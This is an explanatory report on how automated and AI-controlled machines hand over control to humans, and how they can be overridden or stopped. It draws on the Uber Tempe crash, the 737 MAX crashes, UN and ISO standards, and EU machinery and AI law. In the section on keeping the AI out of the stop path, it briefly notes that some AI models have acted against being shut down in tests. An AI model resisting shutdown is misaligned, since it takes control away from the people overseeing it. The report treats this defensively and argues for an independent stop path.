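The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what a car must do if its driver does not respond to a request to take over. It covers cars that keep to their lane and control their own speed, up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver need not steer or watch the road but has to be available to take over. When the car requests a takeover, it keeps driving, switches off any film or game on its own displays, and intensifies the request within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a standstill, starting this fallback manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.

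Ten seconds is almost four times the mean of 2.72 seconds. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Some drivers will still be too slow, but their cars will then slow down and stop. Stopping on a motorway carries some risk, but it is far better than having nobody drive the car.

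A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres during 10 seconds' notice. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the fallback manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres. When a handover at a motorway exit is planned, the car must therefore request it at least 524 metres before the exit to leave room to stop. The loader, moving at 2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², needs only 22 metres. Even with 30 seconds' notice it would need just 62 metres, so manufacturers of slow machines have little reason to keep the notice short.

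The 10 seconds apply only while the car can still drive safely. After a severe failure, the car may start the fallback manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself. This agrees with Bainbridge's rule that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge says nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable.

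Separate United Nations rules cover systems that only assist the driver, who remains responsible while using them. The driver may have to notice a hazard without any request from the car.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, also depended on an operator watching constantly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated system was driving at about 44 mph. The operator had instructions to monitor the road and the system, with hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards a phone.

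The NTSB reconstructed what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | What the system detected | Signal to the operator | What the operator did or could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A "vehicle" outside the car's path | None | Even an attentive driver might have missed the pedestrian, because the car was leaving a bend |
| 3.9 | A "vehicle" travelling in the next lane | None | An attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
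| 2.6 | A stationary "bicycle" outside the car's path | None | Was still looking down |
| About 2 | A "bicycle" travelling in the next lane | None | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's path | None | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 | A "bicycle" in the car's path | None | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | A collision that the system's permitted braking could not prevent | Tone | Began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

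The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases. The delay gave the system time to check whether the hazard was real, and the operator time to take over. However, nothing told the operator that the delay had begun, and the tone sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. That is less than a third of the shortest average take-over time in the 129 studies.

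An earlier warning might have worked. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had announced that it was switching off, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. With a similar response, the operator could have taken control in time after a tone 5.6 seconds before the crash, but not after one at 2.6 seconds. At 5.6 seconds, however, the system had detected only what it classified as a vehicle, outside its path. If it had sounded a tone for every such object, the operator would have heard tones constantly.

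Automatic braking did not require such an early decision. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard emergency brake would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The brake prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also showed that the brake could stop the car from hitting a dummy or slow it considerably. Uber had disabled this brake during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere, and because the car had no way to decide between conflicting brake commands.

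According to the NTSB, the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, so an attentive person could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The operator had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, and the phone was streaming a video throughout the trip.

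Over-reliance fits this case better than the half-hour limit on vigilance, which does not explain distraction that began with the trip. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. One case is not enough to rule out that this operator would have used a phone in any boring job, but the design had to handle that possibility too.

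### Designing alarms

Uber suppressed braking because it feared false alarms, and the delay removed the warning along with the braking. A manufacturer can avoid this by deciding separately what the machine does and what the operator hears. For the loader, the choice might depend on how much time is left:

| Situation | Time left | What the loader does | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
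| Person in the loader's path | 1 to 2 seconds | Brakes at once | Braking, a tone and the reason on the display |
| Fog ahead | 10 seconds or more | Keeps driving, then stops if nobody takes over | Tone and vibration, stronger after 4 seconds |
| Dirty rear camera | Until the next stop | Continues at half speed | One short tone and an amber bar |
| Routine maintenance due | Days | Keeps working | A message at the end of the shift |

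The first alarm is mainly an explanation of what the loader is already doing, because no operator could respond in time. The maintenance message can wait without a tone, because an operator who hears a tone for everything can't quickly recognise the urgent ones. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and recommended automatic analysis of alarms in large plants. Even a loader can produce several alarms at once. If a blown fuse cuts off two cameras and the radar, the operator needs one message about the sensors' power supply instead of a separate alarm for each sensor.

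A request to take over should use sound or vibration, since people responded to either much faster than to a display alone. But ear protection may block the sound, and an operator may not notice a vibrating seat in a machine that shakes all day. The manufacturer therefore has to test its alarms in a running machine, on people wearing their usual equipment.

False alarms can make a warning ineffective even if the operator never ignores an alarm. After ten false alarms in a morning, it is sensible to check whether the next one is real before braking hard. In the hypothetical excavator example, a driver travelling at 8 km/h who responds to the tone without hesitating stops with only 0.8 metres to spare. If the driver spends one more second checking, the excavator travels another 2.2 metres and hits the person.

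The manufacturer can shorten the check by marking the detected person in the camera picture, so that the driver knows where to look. It can also let the machine brake gently while the driver checks. If the system still gives too many false alarms, a louder tone will not help, because it makes false alarms more annoying but no easier to tell from real ones.

### Monitoring the operator's attention

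Cameras and sensors can check whether the operator is ready to respond. Uber's test cars already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in each car and limited driving-seat duty to four hours per shift. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the monitoring began to address the problem, but it had no figures on how well they worked. Such systems can fail, as in the two BlueCruise crashes, where Ford's monitoring rated both distracted drivers as attentive.

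A camera also cannot detect whether people take in what they see, only where they look. As with Bainbridge's log, an operator may learn to pass the monitor's check by glancing at the yard every few seconds without noticing much. If the machine sounds an alarm whenever the operator looks away, it requires the lengthy concentration that manufacturers should avoid under principle (e).

UN Regulation No. 157 lets drivers look away but requires the car to check that they are still available to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and must request a handover within 15 more seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before the car requests a handover. That delay would be far too long for the car in Tempe, where 5 seconds of inattention were enough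 for a crash, but it is reasonable for a car that can deal with hazards by itself in the meantime.

The Regulation is stricter about the final check before a handover. If the driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the steering wheel, the automated system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This prevents the car from handing over to someone who has grabbed the wheel but is still looking at a phone.

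The loader can use some of these checks without an AI component. The car must request a handover if its driver has been out of the seat for more than a second, and a seat switch could do the same on the loader. The switch cannot detect whether the operator is awake, but it prevents the loader from counting down when the cab is empty.

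## Letting humans override or shut down the machine

Operators may also need to intervene without a prompt from the machine. A wheel loader that mistakes a ditch for level ground will not signal a handover, because it has detected no problem. DGUV Test therefore requires that humans can override the system or shut it down. An override is a human command that takes precedence over the automatic control. The term covers several actions, and a machine may allow some but not others.

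### Five kinds of override

On the invented loader, with an operator in the cab, the five main kinds might work like this:

| Action | Who can do it | From where | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop: end the work in an orderly way | Operator | Stop button in the cab | Several seconds, including lowering the bucket |
| Emergency stop: end a danger | Anyone within reach of a button | Cab and outside of the loader | Braking starts 0.3 seconds after one press |
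| Correcting one action: brake or steer while automatic mode stays on | Operator | Pedals and steering wheel | About a second, if the operator is watching |
| Taking over control: drive by hand | Operator | Driving position | About 4 seconds on average |
| Disabling the automation: keep automatic mode from coming back | Operator or technician with a key | Lockable switch in the cab | A few seconds, once the loader is standing still |

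The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes it easier to stop a machine than to operate it. Under section 1.2.4.1 of Annex III, every workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards, and stop controls take priority over start controls. If a machine has several control positions, section 1.2.2 requires that using one locks the others, except for their stop controls. Two people steering the same machine could cause a crash, but an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay.

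The manufacturer also has to decide what happens to a movement already under way when the operator stops the machine. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises this question for software agents, which might abort at once, finish the current step or undo it. If the operator presses the normal stop while the loader is tipping gravel into the hopper, finishing the step may be best. After an emergency stop, the bucket should stay still unless that is more dangerous than moving it.

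### How an emergency stop has to work

Section 1.2.4.3 sets the legal requirements for emergency stops, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, gives the details. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The button then latches, and the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button. The button must not be able to latch without sending the command, because people who see a pressed button will assume that the machine is safe to approach.

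Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only permits a restart, which requires a separate command. The instructions must tell people to inspect the machine before they release the button.

The emergency stop must work at all times and in every mode, and must override all other functions. But it must not interfere with protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It may also have to leave some parts under power, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece.

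According to ISO, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the emergency stop button. The designer therefore has to plan for them, for example by choosing a stop category that will not throw off the load.

Both documents treat the emergency stop as a backup that cannot replace other safeguards, because it depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching a button. Suppose the loader is moving at 2 metres per second towards a worker, and a colleague sees it. The colleague takes 1 second to react and 2.5 seconds to run 10 metres to the nearest button. With the 0.3-second delay and 2 metres of braking, the loader travels

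2 × (1 + 2.5 + 0.3) + 2 = 9.6 metres.

A sensor that triggers the brakes directly would stop it in 2.6 metres.

The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make the necessary special measures possible. For instance, an emergency stop would not make a flywheel without a brake stop any sooner. Manufacturers cannot use this exemption to justify leaving out a brake, because they must first reduce the risk through design. Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt.

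There is a larger gap for mobile machines. Under section 3.3.3, none of the stopping rules in section 1.2.4 apply to the travelling function. A driver in the cab can brake, but a driverless loader has nobody to do so. For its movement, the Regulation relies on fences or on devices that detect people and obstacles. Read literally, the Regulation does not require a button on the outside of the loader that stops the wheels. ISO 13850 has no general exception for travel, and the manufacturer should fit such a button anyway because being run over is one of the main dangers of a loader.

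### Keeping the AI component out of the stop path

The button should act on a conventional safety controller, which applies the brakes and cuts the power without the signal passing through the AI component. The AI component should receive only a message that the machine has stopped. DGUV Test's Principle 9 supports this arrangement: it gives the safety-related parts of the control system priority over process control, including AI, and requires protection against manipulation by the AI or outsiders.

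Routing the stop button through the AI component's computer would make the button more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times. Suppose the computer is frozen for 0.1 per cent of operating time. If people pressed the button at random moments, one press in 1,000 would fail. But people press it when the machine is behaving dangerously, which a frozen computer can cause. If freezes cause a quarter of all emergencies, a quarter of all presses will fail.

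Some AI models have acted against being shut down in tests, and a separate stop path protects against that too.

The brake pedal also needs to work without relying on the AI component. If it only sends that component a request, the operator can't override it. An override is harder to design for a balancing robot, because the robot needs working control software to kneel before it loses power. The manufacturer can still have a conventional controller receive the stop command and check that the robot is kneeling.

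### Limits on what people may order

The Regulation also limits a remote supervisor to starting or stopping a driverless machine or moving it to safety, and the supervisor cannot order it to suspend its safety functions (sections 3.2.4 and 3.3).

A remote supervisor knows less about the surroundings than someone near the machine. Suppose person detection stops a driverless loader 20 times a week, and 19 of those times the "person" is a flapping plastic sheet. If supervisors could override the stop, and misjudged one real person in 50, they would send the loader towards someone about once a year. If they can't override it, someone has to walk over and remove the sheet, which is inconvenient but much safer.

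Section 3.2.4 lets the supervisor use these powers only with a direct or camera view of the machine and its working area, and only while the protective devices are working. These conditions make sense for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, they also prevent the supervisor from stopping a machine whose camera link or person detection has just failed. Section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede stopping, so the manufacturer should have the machine stop by itself whenever either condition no longer holds.

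These limits conflict less than they appear to with DGUV Test's Principle 2, which says the operator "shall always have the option of gaining full control over the process". Principle 2 is about assistance systems, which usually have an operator beside or inside the machine. Control over the process need not include the power to switch off a safeguard, and Principle 9 ranks safety functions above process control.

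Section 1.2.5 of the Regulation lets people work with a protective device disabled, but only under strict conditions. The mode selector must disable all other modes and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering dangerous movements. Dangerous functions may run only under reduced risk, for example at low speed, and only while the operator keeps holding a control. If the manufacturer cannot meet all these conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that make the area safe. An operator standing next to the loader could use such a mode to move it slowly past the plastic sheet, and could stop it at any time by letting go of the control.

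The same person may steer a machine as its driver but not as its supervisor. Under Annex III, someone who guides a machine by remote control is a driver, so a manufacturer could offer a remote driving mode in addition to supervision. That mode would have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machines, including the automatic stop when the validation signal fails.

### The Boeing 737 MAX trim system

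People may have an override and still be unable to use it in time. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic trim system, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on the two flights. MCAS was conventional software, but the crashes show how hard it can be to choose the right override under pressure.

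NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two ways to override MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse its nose-down trim with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS pushed the nose down again after 5 seconds if the sensor reading was still too high. They could also disable the automatic trim entirely with two cutout switches.

On the Lion Air flight, the nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered them with the trim switches, but did not fully counter the last few.

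A different crew had the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed. But the aircraft's log did not record this procedure, so the next crew could not learn from it which override had worked. Indonesian investigators listed the omission among the contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

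The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches after the second nose-down command. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim and left them with only a hand-operated wheel, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, the automatic system pushed the nose down again.

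Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser moving by itself, but not the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. On the real flights, the captain's control column vibrated to warn of a stall, and alerts reported conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that the crew had no immediate indication that would have let them connect the nose-down movement with the right procedure.

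The pilots were also largely unaware that MCAS existed, according to the US House Transportation Committee (2020). The committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assumed 4 seconds. The first nose-down command on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds, so a pilot who took that long would have responded only after it ended.

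Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the second crash. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French and US investigators criticised it harshly, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Even if the crew made mistakes, the design left little room for error because it depended on them responding immediately and correctly.

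The loader's manufacturer can avoid several of these problems. If the operator has to steer away from the same ditch twice, the second correction should end automatic mode. The power steering and brakes should keep working when the operator disables the automation. The manufacturer should also test whether operators find the right control while all the alarms the fault would trigger are sounding.

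### Control transfer in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) offers a more systematic way to plan overrides. It is mainly guidance and covers all kinds of AI systems, not just machines. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for some systems.

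Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it makes its state known to the controller, who may be an authorised person or another system, and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The 737 MAX largely allowed pilots to control it, since the cutout switches did stop MCAS, but it did poorly at making its state known to them. A system that can no longer receive or carry out instructions is in an "out of control state", which may result from a lost connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem.

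Controllers act through control points, which on the loader include the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the bucket lever. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), and may have to confirm this. After taking control, the operator still has to turn the wheel to steer the loader.

If the automatic control releases the steering before the operator takes hold of it, nobody is steering. If the operator takes hold first, both may steer at once, so the manufacturer has to specify that the operator's commands take priority. The manufacturer must also decide which controls transfer together, because an operator who brakes may believe they have taken over completely while the automatic control is still steering.

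TS 8200 separates the cost of control from the cost of transferring it. The cost of control includes time, space, energy and materials, as well as effects on the surroundings. At 2 metres per second, the loader travels 8 metres during a 4-second transfer. Stopping it might leave a queue of trucks at the hopper. Some effects are irreversible, such as concrete setting in a stopped mixer. Estimating these costs helps the manufacturer choose between overrides in advance, so the operator does not have to choose in an emergency.

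During a transfer, the operator may not know what the loader is about to do, and the loader may be unable to detect whether the operator is ready. TS 8200 recommends designing the transfer to remove or reduce this uncertainty, and it provides for testing whether the control works.

The general advice in TS 8200 does not always suit machinery. If a system fails to reach the state the controller ordered, TS 8200 allows it to return to its original state and then try again or stay there. That may be reasonable for an office program, but a loader that fails to brake must not go back to driving. Its safety controller should use another brake or cut the power.

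TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one providing the AI and the other providing the control. It also warns that designers can never identify every state of a deep learning system in advance. Both points support a separate stop path, because a stop that bypasses the AI component can still work when the AI is in a state its designers did not foresee.

### Machines that nobody can reach

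A button on a moving robot is of little use to someone who would have to step in front of the robot to press it. The manufacturer can put buttons around the edge of the working area or give workers wireless ones to wear. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, IDEC, which sells stop devices, recommends wearable ones for this reason. If the radio link added no delay, a wearable button would save the worker in the earlier example the 2.5-second run, and the loader would stop after 4.6 metres instead of 9.6.

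Radio links are less dependable than wires. If pressing the stop button sends a single message and the link loses one message in 100, one press in 100 fails. A safer design uses a validation signal, as remote controls do. The machine runs only while it receives the signal, and pressing the button ends it. A lost message or an empty battery can then stop the machine unnecessarily, but cannot keep it running after someone presses the button.

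Stopping by radio also makes restarting more dangerous, because the person who restarts the machine may not see someone in a blind spot. IDEC's system requires a manual reset before the machine can run again. Wireless buttons should supplement the wired ones rather than replace them, since a worker may leave a wireless button in a jacket or not know that it is switched off.

On a crowded site, the manufacturer has to decide which machines each button stops. ISO calls this the button's span of control, though TS 8200 uses the same term for a set of control points. As a rule, a button should stop the whole machine it belongs to. It may instead stop a group of machines or only part of one, but people must be able to tell what it covers. Under section 1.2.4.4, if several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

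Suppose 20 workers wear stop buttons on a site with 10 driverless machines, and each worker presses the button by accident once in 200 shifts. The site would average one accidental press every 10 shifts. If each press stops the whole site, every machine stops by accident once every 10 shifts, compared with an average of once every 100 shifts if a press stops only the nearest machine.

A stop button that halts only the nearest machine may miss the dangerous one, and a worker in an emergency has no time to select another from a list. The manufacturer could instead have each button stop every machine within, say, 50 metres. This would still require locating workers and machines reliably, and if a location is uncertain, the button should stop the whole site.

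### The moral crumple zone

An override can also expose the person who has it to unfair blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. In her analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed.

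*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but often not the most culpable.

A stop button can shift blame to the operator without preventing many accidents. Suppose the loader has made an error and will hit somebody unless the operator presses the button within 2 seconds. With the response times assumed earlier, which average 4 seconds, only about 11 per cent of operators would press it soon enough to prevent the accident. In the other cases, the manufacturer could point out that the operator had failed to press it in time.

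Operators may also have very little influence on a decision that is formally theirs. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room whose automatic alerts are so much better than the operator's judgement that a rational operator would always follow them. The operator carries out the action but adds nothing to the decision, so their causal responsibility in the model is zero.

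Limiting an operator's choices may not make people hold the developer more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw an AI system that gave them six, four, two or one way to intervene. The number of options did not affect how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

One reply is that this is a reason not to rely on the operator, but people should still have a way to stop the machine. Without a button, the one accident in nine that it prevents would happen too. The manufacturer should provide the button but design the other safeguards as if nobody will press it in time. This matches the rule that an emergency stop is only a backup, and the Regulation's rule on foreseeable human errors.

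ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes into account how easily a driver could avoid harm. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that this assumes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to driverless vehicles. A machine manufacturer should rely on an operator's response only after measuring it under realistic conditions. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB called for better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots will respond.

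Another reply is that analysis can show when blame is fair. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* proposes examining what the operator's role involves and whether it demands too much or contains conflicting duties. An operator who must keep the loader working quickly but also stop it at the slightest doubt has conflicting duties. An operator who watches videos while responsible for monitoring may deserve some of the blame, even if the company deserves more.

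*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an alternative in which several people share responsibility across a system's life and each person's share can be traced. For the loader, the manufacturer would be responsible for whether an average operator can use the override in time, the employer for training and working hours, and the operator for using the override when they reasonably could. This would require the manufacturer to record when the danger became visible to the operator, how much time was left, and whether anyone pressed the button.

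## How the requirements become binding and are checked

DGUV Test's six duties bind a manufacturer only where a law contains the same duty or a contract refers to it. Two European Union laws contain similar duties, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Since July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems no longer apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission must use them as the model for additions to Annex III.

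### The six duties in the two laws

| Duty | Annex III, sections | AI Act, articles | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe functions and performance limits | 1.7.4, 1.7.5 | 13, 15 | Loose: only the AI Act asks for accuracy figures |
| Raise the safety level with automation and risk | 1.1.2, 1.2.1 | 9 | Loose: both start from the risk, but neither has a scale for automation |
| Display the functional status | 1.1.6(g), 1.2.2, 1.2.5 | 13, 14 | Loose: Article 14 requires that people can monitor the system but prescribes no display |
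| Monitor for faults and go to a safe state | 1.2.1, 1.2.6 | 15 | Loose: Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as one option |
| Make the interface ergonomic | 1.1.6 | 14 | Loose: Article 14 covers over-reliance but not fatigue or reach |
| Let humans override or shut down the system | 1.2.4, 3.2.4 | 14 | Close: both provide for stopping the system |

The first row matters most to operators. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metric used, so a matching clause in Annex III would give excavator buyers the miss rate, which section 1.7.4 does not require. However, Article 13 addresses the instructions to the "deployer", usually the employer, so the figure could reach the safety engineer but not the operator.

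The AI Act also has requirements outside the six duties, covering training data, quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. DGUV Test deals with several of these in its other principles.

### The law in December 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then Directive 2006/42/EC remains in force. Which law covers a machine depends on when the manufacturer or importer first supplies that individual machine in the EU, so two identical excavators supplied a day apart can fall under different laws.

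The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of a list in the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products under Section A laws in addition to the product law, but they apply to products under Section B laws only once the product law contains them.

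The Commission must therefore add equivalent requirements to Annex III through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament and Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the text by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers might then know the final wording only four months before it applies, which is little time for anyone designing a machine.

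Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. This rests on the presumption of conformity. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show why it does not. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

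The interim rule creates a presumption only for the requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems", and the delegated acts have not yet added most of them. The rule is also unlikely to help a manufacturer with brakes, stop buttons or anything else that the AI Act's standards do not cover.

### Whether the change leaves a gap

A group of member states led by Germany, supported by industry federations, wanted to move every product law in Section A, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. Negotiations broke down over this at the end of April 2026, and the deal of 7 May moved only the machinery law. The amending law gives the overlap between the two sets of rules as the reason.

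The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the move. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it argues that machinery temporarily has no equivalent regime for AI in safety functions. It says standards can bridge the time until 2028 but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP, which follows European affairs for the French accident insurance system, takes a calmer view. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them. It adds that the requirements of Annex III still apply in full and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

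The timing weakens part of the ETUC's case. The AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products were due to apply in August 2027, but the amending law postponed them by a year for all such products, so machinery would have had the extra year even without the move. The move creates a gap only if the delegated acts are late or set weaker requirements. The Machinery Regulation already has some rules aimed at learning machines, such as the duty to record safety-related decisions. But Annex III has no requirements for the quality of training data, and the interim rule adds none.

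The ETUC's other worry is that lawmakers might narrow the term "safety component", which determines whether an AI system can count as high-risk. Under the new wording in the AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The system's provider determines that purpose, and a recital excludes systems that solely assist the user. An automatic brake could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if its manufacturer describes it as assistance, much as it can fall into DGUV Test's class C instead of class D. However, the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, which might include a brake that drivers have come to rely on.

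Manufacturers also have to work with two definitions of "safety component". Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as independent of those in product laws. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as something that a company sells separately, a condition that the AI Act does not include.

### From the risk assessment to the CE marking

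Before selling a machine, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the machine meets every applicable requirement in Annex III. The first step is a risk assessment to determine which requirements apply and what protection each hazard needs. The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with the drawings, calculations and test reports. If safety depends on sensor data, as it does on a driverless machine, the file must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where appropriate, the data and the testing. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

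The technical file is for authorities and test bodies. It may contain the best evidence of how often a camera system misses people, but the driver's employer, as the buyer, has no right to see it.

Who checks the file depends on the type of machine:

- For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone.
- For the types in Annex I, Part B, the manufacturer may do so only after fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.
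- For the types in Annex I, Part A, a notified body always takes part. It usually examines the technical file and a sample machine and then issues a certificate.

Part A is for products with a serious inherent risk that also meet at least one of four conditions. Two of these conditions fit AI well, namely a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. The other two concern repeated accidents and repeated misuse of standards. The Commission can move products between the two parts, so good standards for AI would weaken the case for keeping it in Part A.

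Certificates issued under the old Directive stay valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for AI, protection against tampering, or both.

Authorities can inspect machines after sale and order a recall. The same minutes list under-resourced authorities as one of three weaknesses in the current system, which the Commission wants to reform. If the manufacturer carried out the assessment alone, an accident investigator may be the first outsider to study its evidence.

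An employer who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, so retraining an AI component after sale may mean repeating the assessment. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If an employer retrains the excavator's detector on local pictures and it gets worse at recognising kneeling people, the risk has increased. But if restoring the old software would solve the problem, it is doubtful that the change meets the rest of the definition.

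### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Part A contains two entries for AI, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. Both entries cover only components or systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system.

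Nearly every person detector on the market today learns before sale and then stays frozen. Whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving is in dispute.

The narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network does not evolve while the machine runs. The drafting history also supports this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed software and machinery with "AI systems" ensuring safety functions, and lawmakers later replaced "AI systems" with the narrower phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

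On the broad reading, the behaviour evolved during training, without anyone programming it, and the word "partially" covers a system that has since stopped learning. The rule's purpose supports this reading, because a frozen network is as opaque as one that still learns, and the missing standards and uncertain methods that justify Part A affect both. The narrow reading would also limit the strictest procedure mainly to products that hardly any manufacturer would try to sell, because ISO/IEC's report TR 5469 allows no learning during operation in a safety function.

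The choice changes the outcome for some products only:

| Use of the neural network | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen; sounds a warning that does not count as risk reduction | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |
| Frozen; built into an excavator as its safety brake | Manufacturer alone | Notified body |
| Frozen; sold separately as a protective device that detects people | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Notified body |
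| Still learning; ensures a safety function | Notified body | Notified body |

The third row follows from Part B, which lists protective devices for detecting people. As long as no harmonised standard covers the AI, a notified body must check such a device on either reading. Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer who develops a detector in-house may approve it alone, which is odd because the same detector would need a notified body's check if the manufacturer bought it.

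This affects which requirements apply as well as who does the checking. Under the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and the coming delegated acts will cover only high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, the built-in brake could be exempt from assessment by a notified body now and from the new AI requirements in 2028.

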